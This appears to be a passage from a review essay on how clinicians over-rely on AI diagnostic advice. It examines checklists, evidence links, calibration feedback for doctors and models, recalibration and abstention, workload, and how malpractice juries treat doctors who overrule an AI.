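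All of this is still conjecture. A PubMed search found no trials that tested a checklist against wrong AI diagnoses in practice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, on writing rather than medicine. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step.

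Before giving their final verdict on the AI's work, one group of participants had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group had to identify the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt is the most effective way to reduce over-reliance is too strong. The accuracy results are also hard to reconcile. In the raw figures, the assumptions group judged the AI's work most accurately, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between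 people and tasks, its odds of a correct judgment were less than half those of people without a prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45).

Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it had worse results. As with SLOW, how much people liked a prompt was a poor guide to its effect. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumptions that participants could choose from in the assumptions prompt, a weakness that a hospital could easily reproduce. If GPT-4o failed to flag a bad assumption when writing a plan, it might well leave that assumption out of the list too. Participants could type in their own, but only if they thought of it unaided.

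### Putting the evidence within reach

Checking takes less effort when the evidence is close at hand. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recorded where 56 medical students, residents and attending physicians looked as they examined 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Half the readers could open a card that named the area to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. Unlike the heatmaps that failed to protect Jabbour's clinicians, the card described what readers should be able to see for themselves.

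When the AI was wrong, readers with the card looked back and forth between the AI's recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, versus 6.0 for readers without the card, and spent 5.1 seconds looking at the X-ray, versus 4.3. They accepted the wrong answer without any recorded check in 31.0% of cases, versus 37.5%, but opening the card itself counted as a check.

The extra looking had little visible effect on their answers. Readers with the card rejected the wrong recommendation 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for readers without it. Each group made about 168 such decisions, so the difference amounts to roughly nine decisions, and Han and colleagues sensibly do not treat it as proof of better diagnosis. Even with the card, readers accepted more than four in ten wrong answers to a yes-or-no question. They may have made some of those mistakes without AI too, but the study cannot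 show this because nobody read the X-rays without it. A reader can look at the right part of an image for longer and more often, and still not recognise what is there.

Written evidence may be easier for non-specialists to judge. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. With one click, participants could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict, on the same screen. They chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

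Participants used it 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Keeping the evidence on the same screen may make people much more likely to read it, though these participants also had little else to do.

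The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. The groups differed in the explanation they got. Some participants read the AI's reasons for its verdict, some read its reasons for being more or less certain, and some got no explanation. These differences didn't clearly change how often participants used wrong verdicts. But 83% of those with no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. A fluent summary of the evidence seems to have partly replaced reading it. Participants who trusted the AI more also relied less on the documents, although the relation was fairly weak.

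For doctors using AI, this suggests linking each of the AI's claims to the laboratory result or note that supports it, preferably on the same screen. The link should open the original entry, not the AI's paraphrase. If the AI invented an electromyogram, there would be no entry to link to, and software might detect the gap before the doctor did.

Showing people more of an AI's workings can also make them agree with it more often without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The AI assessed each car's photographs and technical specifications separately, then gave an overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw the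 two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The richer display improved overall accuracy by about 5 points, but only because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. The display's effect was roughly the opposite of a warning's. With changes of this size, the display would raise overall accuracy if the AI was right in more than about 47% of cases and lower it otherwise. Even when overall accuracy rose, patients for whom the AI was wrong would be worse off. The drop in overriding wrong advice is less certain than the rise in following right advice, because the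 AI was wrong on only a quarter of the cars. Every group was less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

The separate assessments persuaded people mainly when they agreed. When the two conflicted, people behaved much as they did when they could not see the conflict. This was a slightly unfair test, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right just as often when its assessments conflicted as when they matched. Participants had no way of knowing that, and in most real systems an AI is probably more likely to be right when its assessments agree. Still, a doctor who sees an AI's reading of the scan match its reading of the notes could easily mistake the two readings for separate opinions, even though one model produced both.

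### How much clinicians say they check

Any check depends on people carrying it out. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital about using AI to draft clinical documents. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in the analysis, 56 used it at least weekly. They mostly used ChatGPT, and mostly for referral letters and discharge letters or summaries. They reported checking an average of 70.3% of the drafts line by line before adding them to the record.

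Almost two-thirds of them (64.3%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding. That figure counts only the errors people noticed, and people who check less will notice fewer. The 70.3% is more likely too high than too low, since few professionals like to admit signing letters they haven't read closely.

The survey covered documents, and clinicians may check diagnoses differently. A letter is easier to verify because the doctor can compare it with the record, while a wrong diagnosis may fit everything in the record so far. But a surprising diagnosis attracts more attention than a routine letter. In the survey, users who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check a smaller share of its drafts (a correlation of −0.31). If clinicians decide for themselves when to use a checklist, those most likely to accept a wrong answer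 would therefore tend to skip it.

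## Calibration feedback for clinicians and for models

A clinician who checks an AI's answers less because she trusts it needs a way to find out whether that trust is justified. Calibration feedback could show her, and developers could use it to correct the model's reported confidence. Feedback to clinicians has often had disappointing results, partly because medicine seldom provides the kind people learn from.

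### Forecasters and doctors

American weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. Since 1965 they have routinely given the public a probability of rain instead of a yes or no. In the year from April 1967, the US Weather Bureau compared more than 16,800 of its shortest-range forecasts with the actual weather. The stated chances of rain differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points. Earlier forecasts were less well calibrated. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most levels of confidence. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later results partly to years of practice at stating probabilities.

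Weather forecasters get prompt, frequent and nearly unambiguous feedback. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain soon learns whether it rained, and makes another forecast the next day. But her measured calibration can still depend on how rain is defined. One set of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, looked very well calibrated if a trace of moisture (less than a hundredth of an inch) counted as rain, but the forecast probabilities looked too high if it did not.

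Doctors get much worse feedback than weather forecasters. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points out that an error may never come to light, and that patients see so many doctors that each one often never learns how the case ended. The feedback doctors do get is selective. Butler, Taft and colleagues (2024), in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, interviewed 11 emergency clinicians in Utah, one of whom said that they often hear nothing unless treatment fails and the patient comes back. Treatment also makes outcomes harder to interpret. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a patient with a virus who takes antibiotics for supposed pneumonia will usually recover, and the doctor may take the recovery as proof that the diagnosis was right.

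Butler and colleagues built a tool that compares clinicians' initial diagnoses with the chest image and the discharge diagnosis. Across the department, 65% of patients admitted with an initial diagnosis of pneumonia had a chest image that supported it, but only 26% had pneumonia as a discharge diagnosis. The clinicians' accuracy therefore depends on which measure is used, and neither is perfect. A clinician who writes "possible pneumonia" and starts antibiotics to be safe hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The clinicians generally liked the tool, but their reactions to the figures ranged from implicit trust to deep scepticism.

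Some scepticism is reasonable, because a single clinician has few cases. Ten pneumonia cases in a year were enough to qualify for the interviews. A doctor who is right 70% of the time in the long run could easily get from four to nine of ten cases right, and sorting those ten by how confident she was would leave very few at each confidence level. *Calibrate Dx*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, takes individual clinicians through choosing a diagnostic task, selecting past cases and evaluating how they did. This lets them look for outcomes instead of waiting for them, but they are still limited to the cases they have had.

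### Feedback on easy cases and on hard ones

Researchers can supply the missing outcomes in an experiment. In *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) gave 42 medical specialists and 43 second-year students three written cases. About half of the participants saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without feedback. The researchers scored both confidence and accuracy as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average gap between the two scores was 0.18 for participants who had received feedback earlier and 0.26 for the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

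Kuhn and colleagues tested the same kind of feedback on harder cases. Sixty-nine general practice residents in Rotterdam each diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. After each case, 34 of them saw the correct diagnosis next to their own.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic score (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.42 | 0.46 |
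| Confidence minus accuracy, all cases | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, wrong diagnoses | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, right diagnoses | −0.25 | −0.35 |

Feedback did not improve calibration. The small differences across all cases could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that residents who received feedback were more underconfident about the diagnoses they got right. The researchers had hoped for the opposite, but this result came from an analysis they added afterwards, so it needs to be replicated.

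The raw ratings suggest that feedback may even have made the residents' confidence a poorer guide to which cases needed a second look. Without feedback, they were 1.2 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and with feedback the difference was 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues did not test whether that change was significant.

The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Nederhand's participants scored 0.79 on average and Kuhn's scored 0.42. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that people use feedback to set a general level of confidence instead of learning to judge each case. Feedback on a run of easy cases would then teach a doctor to be confident, which suits the next easy case, but feedback on a run of hard ones would make her cautious even about the diagnoses she gets right.

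Nederhand's results fit this account fairly well for the specialists, who scored 0.91. If they had reported full confidence every time, their average gap would have been about 0.09, smaller than their 0.14 with feedback. They could therefore have improved just by learning that the cases were easy. The students scored 0.66 across all six cases, so the account fits them less well, unless the last three cases were easier for them. Kuhn's residents could have matched the no-feedback group by reporting the lowest confidence every time.

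Difficulty mattered in the same way when medical interns read chest X-rays. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports an experiment in which 116 interns read 20 X-rays and then ten more without feedback. During the first 20, one group got no feedback, another learned whether their answers were right, and a third also saw explanations. The researchers measured how closely confidence tracked accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For easy X-rays, the figure was 0.06 for the group without feedback, 0.11 for the group told only whether they were right, and 0.22 for the group that also saw explanations. For difficult X-rays, it was 0.01 or 0.02 in all three groups.

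The interns who got feedback also became better at reading X-rays. They were right 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 49% for the others, while their average confidence was only about 6 points higher. Much of the apparent gain in calibration therefore came from this higher accuracy, which is good for patients, rather than from the interns getting better at judging how sure to be.

A 1962 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found that training can improve calibration without improving accuracy. Students judged from personality-test results whether men were psychiatric or medical patients. Calibration training lowered one group's confidence from 78% to 74%, while its accuracy stayed at about 68%. Training another group in a few simple rules also improved its calibration, but by raising its accuracy from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%.

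Kuhn's residents also never saw a tally of how often they had been right when they rated their confidence 8 or 9, although they saw the correct diagnosis each time. In 1958, Adams and Adams gave such tallies to 14 people, who judged in each session whether 156 pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. By the fifth session, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had fallen by an average of 48%, whereas it rose by 36% among six people who never learned their scores.

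So people can learn calibration from several hundred answers on one kind of task, but the skill may not transfer to other kinds. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) also improved people's calibration through training, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A doctor might therefore need separate training for chest pain and for rashes, and few doctors see hundreds of cases of each with known outcomes.

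### Learning when to trust the AI

A clinician who uses an AI also has to learn when it is more likely than she is to be right. She is unlikely to learn this from experience unless she finds out how her cases turn out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had repeated conversations with an AI adviser and adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when the researchers showed them the right answers. Without those answers, an AI that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The researchers limit this conclusion to subjects that people don't confidently understand themselves. A doctor has more knowledge to draw on, but the finding may still apply to her because she is most likely to consult an AI about the cases that puzzle her.

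Feedback on outcomes alone may not be enough either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians online for two experiments, 105 for the first and 118 for the second. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

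The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the treatment had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
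|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians followed the AI's labels when they treated patients and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, their own decisions made the labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment 70% of both groups recovered and the ratings differed by just as much.

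The physicians also had less evidence than Vinas and colleagues imply. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, recovery rates in two identical groups can easily differ by 15 points by chance. A physician who began by trusting the AI could reasonably have kept believing in a modest difference. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since nobody knew anything else about the disease.

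The physicians' belief in a useless treatment is harder to excuse. They may have reported the recovery rate among treated patients, which was 70%, instead of how much the treatment raised it. That would fit their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group but not their lower ratings for the rest. The AI may also have had little to do with this mistake, since people often credit a worthless remedy when most patients recover anyway, and the experiments included no physicians who worked without the labels.

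A summary would probably have helped physicians more than 60 separate outcomes did. A physician who read that treated patients had recovered equally often under both labels would have had trouble believing the labels, just as a running count of disagreements could have revealed that the AI in the heart-sound experiment was failing. But a summary has to cover many cases to be precise. If an AI is right 85% of the time, a clinician who learns the outcomes of 50 of its diagnoses can only estimate its accuracy as between roughly 75% and 95%. She would need far more outcomes to learn that it diagnoses rashes well and chest pain badly.

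A third approach is to give the clinician feedback on her own confidence. Suppose she is 90% sure of her diagnosis and the AI is 85% sure of a different one. She will naturally keep her own. But if the AI's confidence is well calibrated and she is right only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure, the AI's diagnosis is more likely to be right. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and Wang, 2024) reports three studies of ways to correct people's self-confidence. Correcting it improved the joint performance of people and AI, and made people's reliance on the AI more rational in some respects, though not in all.

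The AI's answer changes the clinician's confidence. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners, wrong AI advice on skin lesions cut the share of correct diagnoses by 24 points and raised the doctors' confidence by 5.7. A doctor who had learned to interpret her own feeling of certainty would have to do so before seeing the AI's answer, because afterwards some of that certainty would come from the AI.

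### Correcting the model's confidence

Developers can give a model far more feedback than any doctor will get. The simplest method, *recalibration*, corrects the model's stated confidence without changing the model itself. Developers collect cases with known diagnoses that were not used in training, run the model on them, group its answers by stated confidence, and count how many were right at each level. For new cases, software then replaces the model's stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that level. In this invented example, the model has diagnosed 1,000 cases with known diagnoses.

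| Stated confidence | Cases | Right answers | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 60% | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The model got 71% of the cases right, but its average stated confidence was 83.5%. The correction removes this 12.5-point gap. The developers should then check it on a fresh set of cases, because any correction appears to work perfectly on the cases used to calculate it.

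If they can see the model's token probabilities, they can adjust those directly. A common way is to divide every raw score by a number *T*, the *temperature*, before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(ℓ(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(ℓ(j) ÷ T)

In the earlier example, with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, option A had a probability of about 76%. With *T* set to 2, this falls to 51%, but A is still the most likely answer. Developers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the known cases. Adjusting this one number can improve calibration considerably, as Mariya found with medical exam questions.

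Recalibration makes the model's confidence more honest but barely helps anyone pick out its wrong answers. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, shows why. One can split it into three parts:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + Σ (n ÷ N)(r − a)² − Σ (n ÷ N)(a − c)²

Here *c* is the overall share of right answers, *n* is the number of cases at one confidence level, *N* is the total number of cases, *r* is the stated confidence at that level, and *a* is the share of right answers there. The first term reflects how hard the cases were for the model. The second penalizes poor calibration. The last rewards resolution, which is how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

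In the example, the three parts are 0.206, 0.016 and 0.024, which gives a score of 0.198. Recalibration removes the 0.016 and lowers the score to 0.182. Resolution stays at 0.024, though it would be 0.206 for a model that separated its right and wrong answers perfectly. After recalibration, a doctor can expect about 85 of every 100 answers marked "85%" to be right, but she still can't tell which ones are wrong.

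To improve resolution, developers have to change the model or find a better signal, such as the token probabilities that Bentegeac's team found more informative than stated confidence. One possibility is to train the model with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence of *q*, its expected penalty is

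(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

A model with a 70% chance of being right increases its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30 if it states 100% instead of 70%. A logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.2 if the model stated 70%, 4.6 if it stated 99%, and infinite if it stated 100%. Ordinary exam marking doesn't discourage exaggerated confidence, since a guess can earn a point but never lose one.

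Developers can also let the model *abstain*, or give no answer, when its confidence falls below a threshold. If the model in the table abstained whenever its corrected confidence was under 50%, it would answer 800 cases and get 620 of them right, or 77.5%. Without the correction, it would never abstain, because its lowest stated confidence was 60%.

Abstaining in those 200 cases would withhold 110 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the doctor is without the model. If she would get 55% of the cases right unaided, she does better alone than by following a model that is right in 45%. If she would get only 35% right, she would make about 20 fewer correct diagnoses alone than by following the model. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold for abstaining at the doctor's own accuracy on cases of that kind. The threshold would be higher for a specialist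 than for a trainee, and low on cases that nearly everyone finds hard.

### When the patients change

A correction to an AI's stated confidence holds only for patients like those whose data it was fitted to. Suppose an AI diagnoses a disease from a finding that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. In an emergency department where half of the patients it assesses have the disease, the odds after the finding are 4 to 1, so the diagnosis is right 80% of the time. In a general practice where 10% have it, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, so the same diagnosis is right only 31% of the time. Software with a correction fitted in the emergency department will still display 80% in the general practice, because the finding is the same.

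A correction can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups of questions. Boie's six models were on average much better calibrated on skin questions than on preventive medicine. A single adjustment for both may be too strong for skin questions and too weak for preventive medicine. People have the same problem. In a 1960 experiment, five practised listeners seemed well calibrated overall at identifying words through noise, but were overconfident about the words that were hard to hear and underconfident about the easy ones.

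The remedy is to repeat the correction with local patients, and again whenever the developer replaces the model. To check that the model is still right about 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence, within 5 points, a hospital would need about 250 cases at that confidence level with known outcomes. A busy hospital can collect that many for common complaints but would struggle to for rare diseases.

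Like doctors, the hospital has always had trouble knowing which diagnoses were right. In Butler's department, a model recalibrated against chest images would report very different confidence from one recalibrated against discharge diagnoses. If clinicians follow a wrong AI diagnosis all the way to discharge, it will be recorded as correct, and recalibrating on such records would make the AI more confident in its mistakes.

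### What people do with a percentage or a silence

A well-calibrated percentage is useful only if the doctor gives it the right weight. Wording that matched the model's probabilities helped the people in Steyvers's experiments. But Agarwal's radiologists gave an AI's percentages too little weight, and a red flag led Fogliato's radiologists to overestimate a tiny difference.

When an AI abstains, the doctor has no percentage to misread, but the abstention may change how she treats the AI's other answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 members of an online panel, who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group every time, but showed the other "No advice available"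 on two of the middle four decisions. The second group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful.

The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice. Among people who rated themselves highly on financial skill, 53.3% switched if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had not. Among the rest, 68.1% switched if it had sometimes abstained and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Before the first abstention, the self-rated experts in both groups had accepted advice about equally often. After that, acceptance fell among those who always got advice and held up among those who sometimes did not.

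Wolczynski and colleagues think the AI's abstentions saved self-rated experts the effort of weighing another recommendation. These participants did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for an increase in acceptance of only 2.3 percentage points, so something else must explain most of the 15-point difference. Perhaps people who thought well of their own judgment respected the AI more when it didn't always give a recommendation. This is also a guess, since the researchers found no sign that abstention made these participants more confident in the AI's advice.

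This result raises a concern about using abstention as a safeguard against overconfident AI. All of the AI's advice was sound, so accepting more of it was harmless or beneficial. The AI withheld advice at random, so its silences gave no indication of when it was likely to be wrong, but they still made self-rated experts more willing to follow it. If doctors reacted the same way to an AI that abstained when unsure, they would accept more of its remaining answers, including the confident mistakes that its threshold failed to catch.

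In the earlier example, abstaining cuts the model's wrong answers from 290 to 180. If doctors had accepted 38% of the 290 and now accepted 53% of the 180, accepted errors would fall only from about 110 to 95. Most of the benefit of withholding 110 wrong answers would be lost. Doctors would also accept more of the right answers, so they might still do better overall. But a developer who counted only the errors withheld would greatly overstate the protection.

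### Why models are better pupils

On this evidence, calibration feedback suits models better than people, and not only because developers can supply much more of it. Kuhn's residents seem to have lowered their confidence after a run of mistakes, but they lost more confidence in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones. Recalibration software is designed to lower a model's confidence after such a run while keeping its answers in the same order, from most to least certain.

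A doctor has one advantage over recalibration software, because she can notice that her patients are unlike those she trained on and may become more careful before seeing any outcomes. The software adjusts only when somebody gives it new cases.

Even with a corrected model, the doctor still has to weigh its 85% against her own judgment, and her confidence may be off by more than the model's. Few outcomes are known, so it makes sense to follow up the cases where she and the AI disagreed. If she is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 85%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about a third of them. Following up those cases would show her who tends to be right when they differ, and on what kind of patient. It would not reveal the errors they share, so somebody should also follow up a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

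## Workload, legal liability and hospital monitoring

Following up old cases takes time, as do most of the other safeguards. A hospital can tell its doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, or to trace each finding the AI cites. How carefully they do it will depend on how busy they are and what they expect to happen if they wrongly overrule the AI.

### Minutes added and minutes saved

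Only a few of the experiments described so far measured how long a safeguard takes. The last column of the table assumes that a doctor uses the safeguard for 20 patients a day.

| Safeguard | Extra time per case | Extra time for 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| SLOW checklist | 11 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Recording a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's | 92 seconds | 31 minutes |
| Written reflection on the alternatives | 3.5 minutes | 70 minutes |

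The 11 seconds could be due to chance. The Brazilian researchers also fixed the length of the reflection, so a practised doctor might need less time. Even so, half an hour a day is a lot to ask of a busy clinic. Using commit-first for only one patient in five would cut that to about six minutes, but someone would have to know which patients needed it, and an AI's confidence doesn't reliably show this.

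Hospitals often buy AI to save time, and any check on it uses up some of that time. Breast screening gives a rough idea of how much. Two radiologists reading the mammograms of 1,000 women make 2,000 readings. Sánchez reports that AI cut the reading work by 44.2% in Sweden's MASAI trial, which would leave about 1,116 readings. Suppose the radiologists had to make each of those readings without the AI's marks and then look again with them. If the second look took as long as the first, the work would equal 2,232 readings, more than the 2,000 needed without AI. The programme would still save time if the second look took less than 79% as long as the first. The second look would probably be that short, since Fogliato's veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image whether or not they recorded their findings first.

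It is harder to tell whether an LLM that advises on diagnosis saves time, because a doctor who consults one about a puzzling patient has added a step to her work and may not have removed any. The saving is more obvious with paperwork, where staff at the Romanian hospital reported checking only about 70% of AI drafts line by line. Time pressure also changes how people use the advice. The pathologists, for example, relied more on the AI when they had ten seconds per image. A hospital that fills the saved time with extra patients may therefore weaken the checks it relies on.

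### Telling doctors who is responsible

A doctor may check less if she thinks somebody else will answer for the mistake. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested this by randomly assigning 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups. They analysed 96, 24 per group, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from the national licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician gave a first diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the software gave the physician the option to revise; otherwise, the physician went on to the next case.

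The groups differed only in the software's messages about responsibility, which consisted of a statement at the start and prompts during the cases. The *full responsibility* group was told that the physician alone was accountable, and the *equal responsibility* group was told that the physician and the AI shared accountability equally. The *dynamic responsibility* group saw reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such arrangement.

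| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group's diagnostic accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference, perhaps because physicians in the control group already assumed they were. The equal group was the least accurate, though its shortfall against the control group could be due to chance. Its larger gap between confidence and accuracy was almost certainly not due to chance.

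Liu and Wu define that gap as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. If the difference were calculated for each case, a gap of 0.040 would mean that physicians were almost certain whenever they were right and had almost no confidence whenever they were wrong. The figures make more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy, the measure called bias at the start. Average confidence would then be about 76% in the dynamic group and 74% in the control group, so the dynamic group's smaller gap would come almost entirely from better diagnoses. The equal group would have been 88% confident on average and right half the time.

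It is unclear why the diagnoses got better. The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Their first diagnoses were also about equally accurate, yet the dynamic group finished 22 points ahead of the equal group. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was usually right, as one would expect on exam questions, revising more often should have helped the equal group too. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the dynamic group accepted more good advice or rejected more bad advice, and only rejecting more bad advice would show protection against an overconfident AI.

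The researchers think that shared responsibility made physicians less vigilant and that a reminder at the moment of disagreement made them check, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. They registered the trial with a clinical registry only afterwards, though they had filed their plan elsewhere before collecting data. The idea is still worth testing again, because software that already records the doctor's diagnosis first could easily add such a reminder. Liu and Wu acknowledge, however, that doctors who saw the reminder every day might stop reading it.

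### Overruling an AI and losing in court

An on-screen message is a weak substitute for the threat of a lawsuit. Bettelheim (November 2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The main evidence is an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

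Each group of jurors read a different version of what the AI had done. The table shows how often each group sided with the patient, using figures from Brown University, Bettelheim and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
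| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist had no clear protection when the AI had made the same mistake, but an AI that had been right raised the radiologist's chance of losing the case by 15 to 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. Some extra blame is fair, since a radiologist whose AI was right had a warning that the others lacked. But jurors know how the case ended, while a radiologist looking at a flag has to decide whether it is one of the AI's false alarms.

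On these figures, a doctor has a selfish reason to defer to the AI. Suppose that they disagree, that one of them is right, and that a mistake in either direction is equally likely to end in court. In the brain-bleed case, she would lose 73% of the time if she had wrongly overruled the AI and 50% of the time if she had wrongly followed it. Following the AI would therefore carry less legal risk whenever she gave it more than a 41% chance of being right, which includes some cases where she thinks it is probably wrong. She has even more reason to defer when the AI has flagged something, because a needless scan seldom leads to a lawsuit.

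Safeguards that work by exposing disagreement, such as a second opinion, a recorded first diagnosis or a checklist, can show a doctor that the AI may be wrong, but they all leave her to act on it. She may be blamed more for acting on it wrongly than for never having noticed. In the interview study *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, some physicians worried about their legal position if their own assessment of a patient differed from an AI's recommendation.

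Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the penalty. The brain-bleed figure of 34% comes from jurors who learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Bettelheim reports that telling jurors the error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital that measures its AI's errors would therefore have error rates to show a jury.

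Jurors were also less likely to find against a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes a second experiment in which 282 people judged the same brain-bleed case, where the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found against him. When he had read it both before and after, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, which is close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment.

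Commit-first thus seems to protect a doctor in front of a jury better than it protected patients in the three experiments with clinicians. Hospitals might adopt it for the legal benefit alone and do little to check whether it improves diagnoses.

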